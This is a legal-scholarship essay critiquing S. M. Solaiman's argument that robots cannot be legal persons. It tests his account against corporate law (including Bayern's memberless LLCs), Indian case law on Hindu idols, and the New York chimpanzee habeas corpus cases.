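# S. M. Solaiman on corporations, Hindu idols and whether robots can be legal persons

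## Solaiman's paper and its test for a legal person

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties. Human beings are the ordinary example, and lawyers call all others juristic persons. Companies are juristic persons everywhere, and in India so are Hindu idols once worshippers have consecrated them. A legal person can own and sell property, and can sue and be sued in its own name. Legal writers have asked for decades whether a robot could also be a legal person.

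In *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees*, S. M. Solaiman (2017) argues that a robot cannot be a legal person. He is a law scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia. His paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, online in November 2016 and in print the following year.

Solaiman starts with the question of liability. In June 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany killed a 22-year-old worker, and prosecutors had trouble deciding whom to charge. He also cites a study that linked surgical robots to at least 144 deaths in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Someone has to be held responsible for such harm, whether the manufacturer, the employer or the machine. Some writers had proposed making the machine a legal person, which Solaiman describes as an attempt to relieve its makers and users of liability. He thinks this would make things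 worse, because people who no longer expect to pay for an accident have less reason to prevent one. He would hold makers or users liable according to their fault, and have compulsory insurance cover accidents that nobody can explain.

That is a policy argument, separate from the paper's main claim that robots are *ineligible* to be persons. One could accept either without the other. For example, a legislature might think robot personhood is a bad idea while having full power to create it.

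The claim also has limits that a quotation can easily omit. Solaiman writes mainly about industrial robots with "some degree of self-control as programmed", but also covers service robots. He thought fully autonomous machines were a long way off. He concludes that robots are "yet to be competent" for personhood, which leaves open the possibility that other machines could qualify. He deals only with legal personality and expressly sets aside whether a robot could deserve moral concern or moral blame.

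### Rights, duties and awareness

Solaiman bases his account of rights and duties on the work of the American jurist Arthur Corbin, who wrote in 1920. If the state will compel P to do something for Q, or to refrain from doing it, then Q has a right, P owes the matching duty, and the two stand in a legal relation. No such relation can exist between a person and a thing. The owner of a car has many legal relations with other people concerning the car, but none with the car itself. The law currently treats a robot as a product or a piece of property, so a robot, like a car, cannot have legal relations unless its legal status changes.

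According to Corbin, the holder of a right should be able to answer the question "What must another do for me?", and the bearer of a duty should be able to answer "What must I do for another?" A landowner, for example, can answer the first by saying that other people must keep off her land, and the second by saying that she must keep off her neighbour's.

Solaiman infers from these questions that a right-holder must be aware of its entitlements, and a duty-bearer of its obligations. This inference is weaker than it looks because the questions identify what a right or duty is, and someone other than its holder can answer them. For example, a baby who inherits a house has a right that strangers stay out of it. She cannot say what the strangers must do, but her guardian can, and a court will enforce her right.

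The test that comes out of this has three requirements:

1. A person must be capable of being a subject of law.
2. Being a subject of law means being able to exercise rights and perform duties.
3. Enjoying rights takes awareness and choice.

The second of these mostly spells out the first, so the test in effect requires the capacity for both rights and duties, plus awareness and choice. The older writers behind the test do not quite agree on either requirement. The American jurist John Chipman Gray argued in a 1909 book that exercising a right takes a will, but that someone can be under a duty without having one. A. W. Machen, writing about juristic persons in 1911, put the weight on duties instead, whereas Solaiman requires both rights and duties.

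He also takes from Gray a list of beings that a legal system might recognise as persons, including infants, angels, animals and idols as well as ordinary adults and corporations. He then studies only animals, inanimate objects and corporations, leaving out human beings. I think this weakens the test somewhat, because infants are the most familiar legal persons who fail the third requirement if they have to meet it unaided.

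### The chimpanzee cases

Solaiman cites New York court cases to support the claim that duties are essential to legal personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, had asked the courts for writs of habeas corpus on behalf of captive chimpanzees. Habeas corpus lets a person challenge an unlawful detention, so the judges had to decide whether a chimpanzee was a person.

In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), the New York Appellate Division, Third Department, decided that a chimpanzee called Tommy was not a legal person. The judges reasoned that society extends rights in exchange for a willingness to accept responsibilities, and that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. They considered companies different because companies are associations of human beings and bear duties in return for their rights. In a footnote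 about people who cannot bear duties either, the judges wrote only that human beings "collectively" can.

The second case concerned Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees that researchers at Stony Brook University were using to study how primates move. Affidavits in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Stanley* (2015) described chimpanzees that recognise themselves in mirrors, use sign language and respond to a death in the group, but Judge Barbara Jaffe of the New York County Supreme Court dismissed the petition. Solaiman concludes from the case that autonomy and self-determination are no basis for legal rights, whether for chimpanzees or for robots.

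*Stanley* only weakly supports this. Despite its name, the Supreme Court in New York is a trial court, and Jaffe held that *Lavery* bound her whether or not its reasoning was correct. Her remark about autonomy is a single sentence. She called the efforts to win rights for chimpanzees understandable and added that "some day they may even succeed". The campaigners also argued that courts in other common-law countries had recognised a river, a mosque and a religious idol as persons, which showed that a legal person need not have duties. That argument bears directly on Solaiman's comparison, but Jaffe did not have to decide whether it was right because *Lavery* settled the case for her.

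*Lavery* is a proper appellate ruling on duties, but it contains a misquotation that came to light only after Solaiman's paper was published. The judges quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person as any being whom the law regards as "capable of rights and duties". Salmond had written "rights *or* duties". Solaiman repeats the sentence from the judgment. Lo, in *What Is A Legal Person?*, describes how the campaigners found the mistake in 2017. He was writing for the side that lost, but other sources support the correction. A court filing by the Nonhuman Rights Project (2017) quotes the dictionary's editor, Bryan Garner, replying that he had marked the passage for correction, and the eleventh edition has "or".

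If the definition reads "rights or duties", a being that has rights but no duties is a person. *Lavery* then loses the support of its best-known definition, but the decision does not depend on that definition alone, because the judges also relied on Gray, on decisions from other states and on their idea of a social bargain.

Infants are a harder problem for the test. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, points out that if a person must have both rights and duties, infants are not legal persons, a result he calls unpalatable. Judge Eugene Fahey of New York's highest court had made a similar criticism when the court declined to hear a later appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee. Fahey (2018) wrote in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* that nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant or a parent with dementia, although neither may be able to bear duties.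 He added that refusing the appeal was not a ruling on the merits.

The New York Court of Appeals issued that ruling four years later, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), when it refused habeas corpus to Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The court voted five to two, as King (2022) reported in *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights*, and in December 2022 it declined to hear the case again.

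The outcome of *Breheny* supports Solaiman. The majority held that an animal's autonomy and intelligence do not determine whether habeas corpus is available, and described corporations as "legal constructs through which human beings act", which is close to his own account. They were more guarded about duties than the judges in *Lavery*, writing that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to assume duties and citing the corrected edition of *Black's* among other references. Their main ground for the decision was that the writ protects human beings because they are human. Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that the holder of a right need not have any duties, and gave children and profoundly disabled adults as examples.

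The majority also told the campaigners to take their case to the legislature. Solaiman allows for this when he says that the courts' requirement holds unless a statute provides otherwise. So the New York cases are good evidence that judges will not create a new kind of legal person because of its abilities, but much weaker evidence that a legislature could not. The cases also all concern animals and a single legal remedy.

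### Own capacities and borrowed ones

Infants are still legal persons because other people make up for what they lack. Kurki calls them passive legal persons because they need others to administer their rights and the law does not hold them responsible for what they do. An active legal person, such as an adult of sound mind, manages her own affairs and is legally responsible for her acts.

A company is in some ways worse placed than the infant, because it has no mind, and Solaiman accepts that it cannot understand a legal command or do anything without human agents. Yet he finds that both a company and an idol, which is a statue, are properly legal persons, because their attributes are "borrowed from human beings". They are borrowed through attribution, the legal rule by which one person's act or state of mind counts as another's. If a manager signs a contract, for example, the company may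 count as having signed it and as knowing what the manager knew.

Borrowing can mean two different things here. The baby's guardian decides and speaks for the baby, but the baby still owns the house and has the right to keep strangers out. Solaiman makes a stronger claim about companies and idols, that their rights and duties are in substance those of their owners, managers or custodians. This second kind of borrowing requires human beings to whom the rights and duties really belong, whereas the first requires only a human being who will act for the entity. He moves between the two without saying so, and an entity might well qualify under the first and fail under the second.

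The outcome depends on how one reads the third requirement. If an entity must have awareness and choice of its own, the industrial robot fails, but so do the company and the idol. If human beings may supply these capacities for it, the company and the idol can pass, but Solaiman then needs a further reason why human beings could not do the same for a robot.

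## How corporations pass the test

A company has no mind, so it can meet the requirement of awareness and choice only through humans. Whether it also has rights and duties of its own depends on what the law means by treating it as a separate person.

### What separate personality does

Once registered, a company has the ordinary powers of a legal person and makes contracts in its own name. In the leading case, *Salomon v Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), the House of Lords decided that a company and its shareholders are different persons in law, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it. Solaiman traces the worldwide recognition of separate personality mainly to this case.

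Separate personality keeps a company's assets apart from its owners' assets. Suppose Ana owns every share in a bakery company, and the company owns a van. If Ana cannot pay her personal debts, her creditors may be able to take her shares, but they cannot take the van, because the company's creditors come first. Neither Ana nor her creditors can withdraw her investment when the company is in trouble. Suppliers can therefore give the bakery credit without looking into Ana's private finances, and if they sue, they need to name only the company. Limited liability protects Ana from the company's creditors. If the company fails owing more than it has, she loses her investment but does not normally have to pay the remaining debt.

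### Three theories of the company

Solaiman takes from the legal scholar Susanna Ripken three theories of what this separate person is.

The artificial person theory treats a company as a legal fiction that exists only because the state agreed to create it. Such a fiction can do very little by itself. The English legal historian F. W. Maitland thought a company could only appoint an agent. In 1929, P. W. Duff imagined shareholders voting at a meeting to appoint an employee, accept an offer and incite a crime. He thought only the appointment would be the company's own act.

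According to the aggregate theory, a company is the people who make it up, so its property, rights and duties are theirs. Supporters of the real entity theory believe that people create a new entity when they organise themselves. In their view, the state only recognises this entity, which continues to exist when its shareholders and managers change.

Solaiman says the predominant view is that companies are real, since they pay taxes and can be liable for civil wrongs and crimes. He considers the aggregate theory largely redundant, because the scattered shareholders of a large modern company cannot keep in touch with one another or control it. Chesterman (2020), however, finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that realism appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges, whose practice best fits the fiction theory.

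Solaiman's own conclusion is closest to the aggregate theory, though neither ranking favours that theory. He decides that a company's rights and duties "effectually refer" to those of the individuals who embody it. Gray, who held a version of the fiction theory, had similarly said that a company's name is basically an abbreviation for individuals and their rights and duties. But Solaiman also reports that English courts repeatedly rejected the idea that a company is only a convenient name, citing *Salomon* among other cases.

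Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, separates the question of what a company is from the question of what it is to be a legal person, which these theories tend to merge. He points out that the nature of a rights holder need not determine which rights it holds. So even if a company were only a group of people, the law could still give it debts that none of those people owe.

### From the company to the people behind it

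Solaiman first argues that a company cannot understand an order, so a legal command addressed to it is really directed at the individuals who run it. He follows Machen, who compared the company to a gun sight through which the law aims at the people behind it.

This is right about who has to comply, but it does not show who owes the duty. If a court orders a company to repay a loan of £1 million, the finance director must arrange the payment, but she does not owe the money herself. Solaiman correctly adds that managers can also be personally liable for corporate wrongdoing, citing long lists of penalty provisions in Australia's Corporations Act. But a statute that can hold both the company and the manager liable treats them as two persons.

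He next argues that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, because it reduces the company's value. Chesterman makes a related point about managers, that fines on companies deter crime because the incentives are aimed at the humans in charge. But both points are about the effects of a fine, and people often bear the effects of a penalty imposed on someone else. If a court fines a tenant who then can't pay the rent, the landlord loses money but has not been convicted of anything.

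Limited liability weakens this step further. When a fine or damages award bankrupts a company, the shareholders lose only their stake, and unpaid suppliers or injured people bear the remaining losses. Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), expects this problem to be worse for companies run by AI. Such companies would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business among many of them, each with very little money.

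Solaiman then considers how a company can have the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords explained that courts attribute to the company the acts and intentions of its "directing mind and will", which Solaiman takes to mean only its senior executives. This is good evidence that human beings supply the company's awareness and choice, but it gives little support to the idea that the company's duties belong to them. The rule makes the company guilty as well as the executive, and courts would not need it if the guilt were only ever the executive's.

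Finally, courts sometimes lift the corporate veil, which means they set aside the separation between a company and its owners or managers. Solaiman cites American cases from the 1920s and infers that corporate personhood is not absolute. But lifting the veil is an exception. Chesterman describes it as possible in limited circumstances, to prevent abuse of the corporate form, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that claimants often use it to hold an opportunist liable. A creditor has to give a court a special reason to lift the veil, and would not need one if the company's debts were already the shareholders' debts.

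### Acting, benefiting and bearing losses

The argument conflates three claims about the people behind a company: that they act for it, benefit from it and bear its losses. In Ana's bakery one person may do all three. In a large company the managers act, the shareholders collect the dividends and bear losses up to a limit, and creditors bear the rest. None of these groups has all the company's rights and duties.

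Some corporations have no owners. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, gives the example of nonprofit corporations in California, which may have no members. The board makes all the decisions, including who will sit on it. Human beings act for such a corporation and the public may benefit from its work. It is a legal person even though it has no shareholders to bear the cost of a fine.

If a company's debts and rights are its own, Solaiman cannot say that they are in substance those of individuals. He could make a weaker claim, that every company has people behind it who decide for it and can be held responsible for what it does. Recent writers defend something like this. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes corporate responsibility as ultimately "tethered to identifiable humans", and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) contrasts AI systems with companies, whose decisions can be traced to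 human agents and shareholders. The weaker claim fits all three theories of the company and would still separate companies from robots. But it has to be true of every company, including one deliberately set up without people.

### The memberless company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law already allows such a company. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, first suggested it as a legal structure for software that does business on its own account. His scheme uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American business form whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of the rules by which an LLC runs. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

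1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC, not the software, is the legal person. The operating agreement gives the software's output legal effect, so the software can in practice buy, sell and sue through the LLC. The software need not be intelligent, as long as others can verify its output. One of Bayern's examples is a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them. Those people act for the company as contractors, but they do not own or control it and are not liable for its debts.

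If this works, even the weaker claim fails. Solaiman could reply that the founder is still behind the company because the founder chose the software and its goals. But after the fourth step the founder has no control over the company, need not receive its profits or bear its losses, and might be dead.

### Would the law allow it?

The main objection is to the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, argues that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because New York's statute defines one as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. Virginia's statute lets people form an LLC before it has any members.

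Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern maintains that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change, but Scherer denies that it can. Even if Scherer is right, dissolution only begins a period of winding up, which can last for years and during which the company can still sue and be sued.

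Other scholars doubt Bayern's reading too. Chesterman calls it "somewhat tortured", but he describes the founder adding an AI system as a member, which is not one of Bayern's steps. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, finds it "questionable" that either statute permits an LLC to exist without members.

Bayern has a second version that avoids the problem. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has a member, as the statutes seem to require, but no human owns or manages either. LoPucki accepts that this would work, and thinks it is probably possible under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all American states. His agreement is significant because he is critical of the idea, and his article warns that such companies would flourish first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to catch or punish is an advantage.

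LoPucki also extends the idea to ordinary corporations. Bayern had thought these unsuitable because their directors must be human beings. Delaware, where many American companies register, does require human directors, but LoPucki points out that its statute also lets a corporation's founding document eliminate the board. To test this, he registered BA 230 Corporation, which has no directors and whose manager is another company, BA 230 LLC. Delaware granted the charter, but a judge might still reject the arrangement.

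Scherer's broader objection is that courts would find a company without people absurd and refuse to read the statutes as allowing one. Bayern replies that a court would probably meet the question late, after the company had done a good deal of business. He imagines a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000 and owns it for eight months before the neighbours find out and sue. It is unclear what wrong the neighbours have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. He adds that lawyers also once found single-member companies strange. Only one state has to accept the scheme, because American courts leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

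The version with two companies therefore has the stronger case, but that case depends on how statutes are read, and Bayern concedes that some questions cannot be answered until such companies exist. Showing that he is wrong would not help Solaiman much either, because Bayern's argument would fail on details such as the 90-day rule, which a legislature could change, and not because of the nature of a company.

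### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled the matter. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) still presents the memberless company as a theoretical possibility, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* says only that existing law is more likely to permit an LLC without managers than a partnership without partners. Researchers have turned towards designing companies that software could run under human supervision.

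Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "A-corp", which AI systems would manage but identifiable humans would have to own. Every action of the company would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The proposal keeps people behind the company, as Solaiman would want, but it does so by adding a legal requirement that humans own it. The company would still have its own property and contracts, and its human owners would not make its decisions.

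Legislators have also taken up the question. In July 2026, *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) described a proposed Delaware entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, in a trial supervised by regulators. The state was still considering the law in November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Denying AI personhood would not by itself rule out Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the only legal person.

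## How Hindu idols pass the test

A Hindu idol is an image that people worship as a god or goddess. For centuries, Indian families and rulers have endowed idols, permanently giving land or money for their worship. In the nineteenth century, the courts of British India decided that the idol itself owned these gifts. A human custodian, the shebait, manages the idol's worship and property.

Like a company, an idol can meet Solaiman's requirement of awareness and choice only through humans. Almost everything he writes about idols is based on one 1925 judgment and commentary on it.

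### The Mullick family's idol

*Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925) was an appeal from Calcutta to the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India. Some databases wrongly list it as a decision of the Bombay High Court.

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Hindu from that city, consecrated the idol in a room of his house. When he died in 1846, his adopted son, Jadulal, was two years old. Mullick's will therefore let his widow draw 600 rupees a month for the idol's worship and for religious festivals until Jadulal turned twenty and took over.

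Jadulal later built a hall of worship between two family houses, and in 1888 he signed a deed dedicating it to the idol. Under the deed, nobody could remove the idol from the hall unless the family first provided another temple worth at least as much. Jadulal died in 1894 and his three sons divided the estate. Under a scheme that followed a court case, they took yearly turns running the idol's worship.

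One of the brothers, Pramatha, had received money instead of a house next to the hall, and he set up a home elsewhere. He took the idol there for his turns in 1911 and 1914, and nobody complained. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna, who had recently come of age, objected that the 1888 deed did not allow the move.

### What the Privy Council decided

Lord Shaw, who gave the judgment, described a Hindu idol as a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. He thought this was too well established to need citations. The shebait looks after the idol's interests, with the same powers as the manager of an infant heir's estate.

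A lawyer in the Calcutta appeal had argued that the idols were simply family property, and even that Jadulal could have thrown them into the river. Lord Shaw refused to treat a family idol as a "mere moveable chattel", and held that its custodian has no power to destroy, degrade or injure it.

Lord Shaw read Jadulal's deed as dedicating a building to the idol, which the law recognised as able to receive it. Jadulal had not given away the idol itself, so the gift of the building did not oblige the idol to stay there. Lord Shaw wrote that the idol's will about its location "must be respected", and that the shebait expresses this will.

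He added that a shebait can express the idol's will only if the shebait is running the worship properly and his decision does not get in the way of reverent worship by the rest of the family. The law therefore attributes a "will" to the idol, as it attributes intentions to a company.

### Solaiman's reading

Solaiman concludes from *Mullick* that an idol's rights and duties are "those of the individuals having managerial powers", as he thinks a company's are. He reports that P. W. Duff, in *The Personality of an Idol* (1927), accepts that a recognised idol is as good a legal person as a human being or a company. Solaiman dates this article to 1929. He adds, without citing Duff, that the idol's capacity for rights and liabilities is really that of its managers.

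His own account of the idol's will fits badly with this. He suggests that the idol's will is whatever the law treats as its will after considering the worshippers' interests and the founder's wishes. If the worshippers and founder count, the idol's interests cannot simply be the manager's. In his conclusion, he also says more cautiously that managers or custodians *attend to* the idol's rights and duties. The baby's guardian does this too, and it is compatible with the rights being the idol's own.

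### The missing party

Solaiman does not discuss how the judgment ends. Lord Shaw did not finally decide whether Pramatha could take the idol home. He observed that the rival shebaits in court had been contesting their own rights. Nobody else represented the idol, although the result might "vitally affect its interests".

The Privy Council therefore set aside both Calcutta decisions and sent the case back, so that the idol could appear through a "disinterested next friend" appointed by the court. A next friend is someone who conducts a lawsuit for a party that cannot act for itself. Lord Shaw also wanted the women of the family to join the case. They had a right to take part in the worship but could not become managers, so their interests might need protection.

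This is hard to reconcile with Solaiman's conclusion. If the idol's rights were the shebaits' rights, the dispute between the shebaits would have covered every interest at stake, and the idol would not have needed its own representative. The judges instead thought the idol had interests that its managers might fail to protect.

A next friend does not acquire the idol's property or take on its debts by speaking for it in court, and the judges wanted someone with no stake in the dispute. Solaiman could reply that a next friend is also a human being, but that supports only the weaker claim that an idol needs people to act for it.

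### The worshippers

If the rights really belong to human beings, the worshippers are better candidates than the shebait. The Supreme Court of India came close to saying so in *Deoki Nandan v. Murlidhar* (1956). Sheo Ghulam, who was childless, had built a village temple between 1914 and 1916 and left all his lands to its idol. His nephew eventually became the manager, and a distant relative sued, alleging that the nephew was mismanaging the temple and denying the public's rights in it.

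The judges had to decide whether the temple was public or private, which depended on who was meant to benefit from the gift. They held that an idol owns its property only "in an ideal sense". It cannot use, enjoy, dispose of or protect the property. According to an old Sanskrit commentary they quoted, the phrase "village of the Gods" is figurative, because a god does not use the village as it wishes. The true beneficiaries are the worshippers, who gain spiritually from the chance to worship. The judges found that Sheo Ghulam had meant the temple for the public, partly because he had put people from outside the family on its managing committee.

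*Deoki Nandan* gives Solaiman some support, because the judges said that a gift to an idol is for the good of its worshippers. But the human being Solaiman chose was the idol's manager, who was the defendant in this case and lost. The judges also did not transfer ownership to the worshippers. The property still vests in the idol, and the public who may pray at a temple are a shifting group whom nobody could list.

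The idol can also have duties, as Solaiman's test requires, although he gives no example. In 1969 the Supreme Court decided in *Yogendra Nath Naskar* that an idol counts as an "individual" under the Income Tax Act of 1922, and that the state can tax it through its shebaits. The shebaits have to see that the tax is paid, but the idol owns the income and owes the tax.

### When the shebait is the problem

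The difference between the idol's interests and the shebait's matters most when the shebait has done something wrong. In *Bishwanath And Anr vs Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji & Ors* (1967), the manager of a temple in Kanpur had sold a house belonging to the idol for 10,000 rupees. A worshipper who helped to run the temple sued the buyer and the manager in the idol's name to get the house back. The lower courts found that the price was too low and that the sale had not benefited the idol.

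The buyer's side argued that only a shebait can sue for an idol. Real authority supported this argument, and it is better evidence for Solaiman than anything he cites. In 1904, the Privy Council had said that the right to bring such suits is vested in the shebait, "not in the idol". It allowed a shebait extra time to sue because he had been a minor, which makes sense only if the right to sue was his. B. K. Mukherjea, who wrote a leading book on Hindu endowments, said that one might describe the idol's personality as "merged" in the shebait's.

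Chief Justice Subba Rao accepted that ordinarily only the shebait can represent the idol, but he held that the 1904 case did not cover a shebait who acts against the idol's interests. Mukherjea had made the same exception. Subba Rao reasoned that an idol is in the position of a minor, and that a worshipper may step in when its representative abandons it. Otherwise only the shebait who made a bad sale could challenge it, and he would rarely admit his fault. Subba Rao cited *Mullick* as authority that disinterested people can sometimes represent an idol.

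The idol recovered the house, on condition that the buyer got his 10,000 rupees back. So an idol can win a lawsuit in which its own manager is a defendant, which would make no sense if the idol's rights belonged to the manager.

### The Ayodhya judgment

The Supreme Court set out the theory behind these cases at length in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019). Hindus and Muslims both claimed a site of about 1,500 square yards at Ayodhya, in northern India. Many Hindus believe the god Ram was born there. A mosque had stood on the site until a crowd destroyed it in 1992. The deity Ram and the birthplace itself were plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits, and both sued through a next friend.

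The deity was not a party to the earlier lawsuits over the site. The judges accepted that it needed its own lawsuit, because the leading parties had been pursuing their personal interests without protecting the deity's. The same concern had led Lord Shaw to send *Mullick* back.

Nobody disputed that the deity was a legal person, and the lawyer for the main Muslim party conceded it. The judges still had to explain why, so that they could decide whether the land was a legal person too. They traced the deity's legal personality to the "pious purpose" of continued worship. The statue gives that purpose a physical form, which makes it easier to deal with in law, but the deity's legal personality does not depend on the statue.

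In an older case, a maharaja had given land to support the worship of an idol, and a river later washed the idol away. He installed a new one, but the shebaits refused to perform worship at its site. In 1914 the Calcutta High Court held that the endowment had survived the loss of the statue, so the people who held the land still had to use its income for worship. Similarly, a gift by will can take effect even if nobody has made the idol yet.

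The purpose also limits what a shebait can claim. He may have an interest in the income from the idol's property, but someone who acts as shebait has no independent title to the property itself. If he claims it against the idol, the Supreme Court treats him as a trespasser, and a worshipper can then sue on the idol's behalf. If anyone questions the worshipper's good faith, the court must examine whether the worshipper is fit to represent the idol.

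Parts of the judgment do favour Solaiman. The judges wrote that an object cannot express a will even after it becomes a legal person, and that the rights of artificial persons ultimately serve the interests of human beings. They also quoted Bryant Smith, an American scholar on whom Solaiman relies. Smith agreed that the benefits and burdens end up with human beings, but thought legal personality was useful because it saves courts from tracing them there. One can therefore agree with Solaiman that the idol's rights serve human beings and still hold that the rights belong to the idol.

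The judges refused to make the land a legal person. Had they done so, the worshippers' beliefs alone would have defeated every competing claim to own it. The refusal shows that religious importance is not enough to create a legal person in Indian law. The judges said that in theory anything can be a legal person, but that a court needs a practical reason to recognise one and should give it only the rights which that reason requires.

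### The community behind the idol

The Hindu side received the disputed site, through a trust that the government was to set up, and the Muslim side received five acres elsewhere. Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues that making an idol a legal person gives rights to the community behind it. He adds that this works differently in a conflict between communities than in a dispute within one.

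In the earlier cases of *Mullick* and *Bishwanath*, the idol's legal personality gave courts a way to protect worship from the Hindus in charge of it. At Ayodhya, however, it helped one religious community win land that another also claimed.

Like Solaiman, Singh focuses on the human beings behind the idol, but he identifies them as a whole community instead of a few managers. His view is a persuasive account of who gained from the Ayodhya judgment. It is less exact about who holds the legal rights, because ordinary worshippers did not become owners of the site and cannot sell a share of it.

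### Sabarimala

*Mullick* came up again in April 2026, before nine Supreme Court judges who are considering the limits of religious freedom. Their case grew out of a 2018 decision that opened the Sabarimala temple in Kerala to women aged between 10 and 50. Supporters of the ban had argued that the temple's deity, as a legal person, had constitutional rights of his own. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud rejected this, reasoning that an idol can be a person for limited purposes, such as holding property, without having every right a human being has.

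The nine judges have not yet ruled. One of them, Justice B. V. Nagarathna, said on 25 November 2026 that the verdict was likely by 18 December, as Mohanty (2026) reported in *Sabarimala case*. The judges may not address the legal status of deities, since the case is mainly about worshippers and religious groups. For now, the law on idols remains as the Ayodhya judgment left it.

### An idol in an English court

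Solaiman says that idols are legal persons in India but not in the United Kingdom, and cites *Bumper Development Corporation v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1991). The case concerned a bronze statue of the god Shiva that a labourer had dug up in Tamil Nadu in 1976. Bumper bought it in good faith from a London dealer, who had supplied a false history of its ownership, and the police later seized it. The Indian government, the state of Tamil Nadu, a temple and a sacred object from that temple joined the case to claim the statue.

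In *Bumper*, the English courts upheld the Indian side's claim, which depended on Indian ideas about temples and their gods. This makes it an odd case to cite for the view that English law does not recognise idols. Solaiman is right that legal systems differ about which things are persons, and English law has no doctrine of its own like the one in *Mullick*. But *Bumper* does not show that an English court would refuse to recognise a foreign legal person because it is not human.

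### Whether an idol is a person at all

Kurki raises a more basic objection, that idols are not legal persons, whatever courts say. *Deoki Nandan* makes this easier to believe, because it is odd to call something an owner if it can never use, enjoy or protect its property. One could describe the same arrangements without calling the idol a person, as a fund for worship, a manager with duties, and worshippers who can go to court if he neglects them.

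The objection depends on what "legal person" means. If being treated as a person by the law is enough, Indian idols qualify, because for more than a century courts have let them own property and sue. Kurki needs a stricter definition, under which a court can be wrong about who is a person. Solaiman can't easily adopt one, because he says legal personality depends on what each legal system recognises.

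If Kurki is right, *Mullick* and *Bishwanath* could still be valid rulings on who may sue and who controls temple property, but they would no longer show that a thing can be a legal person. Solaiman would lose one of his two comparisons, and his opponents could not use the idol as a precedent either.

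## Whether robots can pass the test in the same way

Companies can commit crimes even though they have no minds of their own, so some lawyers ask why machines should not. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models. In the first, a person who uses an AI system to commit a crime is guilty, as if the system were a tool. In the second, programmers or users are guilty of a crime they did not intend if it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. Only the third, which Hallevy calls direct liability, makes the system itself guilty. Solaiman quotes his argument for it, that the criminal law already covers companies, so "why should AI entities be different"?

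In *Machines Without Principals*, the Georgetown law professor Vladeck (2014) raises a similar question about compensation. He sees no difficulty in most accidents, because ordinary product liability applies if somebody designed, built or programmed a machine badly. He is concerned with harm that nobody can trace to a human mistake. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts although its makers instructed it never to harm people. In law, an agent who defies instructions and follows its own plan may no longer count as an agent, so the people it worked for may not be liable.

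Vladeck would have courts treat such an accident as proof of a defect, and perhaps divide the cost among the companies that built the car. But he also suggests making the car a legal person, and sees no reason in principle why the law could not treat it as it treats a company. A state could require every driverless car to hold its own insurance policy, which the manufacturer, suppliers and buyer might obtain together. A switch would disable the car if the policy lapsed.

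### Solaiman's replies

Solaiman answers Hallevy that fining or dissolving a company really punishes its owners. But a robot's owner would also lose money if a court ordered the robot scrapped, or fined it and took the money from a fund the owner had provided. So this argument does not distinguish robots from companies unless robots cannot have assets.

Solaiman also says that a robot is a product, whereas a company is made up of people. That is true, but an idol is not made up of people either, and he accepts idols as persons. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) offers a more consistent version of the argument, in which some human groups can hold rights because they are shared projects of human beings, while idols and rivers cannot because they do not matter for their own sake. On this view, a robot could hold rights only if it came to matter for its own sake. This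 would give Solaiman the contrast he wants between companies and robots, but he could no longer accept idols as persons.

Solaiman's remaining reply is that personhood would free makers and users from liability, but that depends on the statute. Under Vladeck's scheme, makers and users would help insure the car and would still be liable for accidents caused by their own mistakes. Solaiman's own alternative, compulsory insurance combined with liability for fault, is close to this and differs mainly in who holds the policy.

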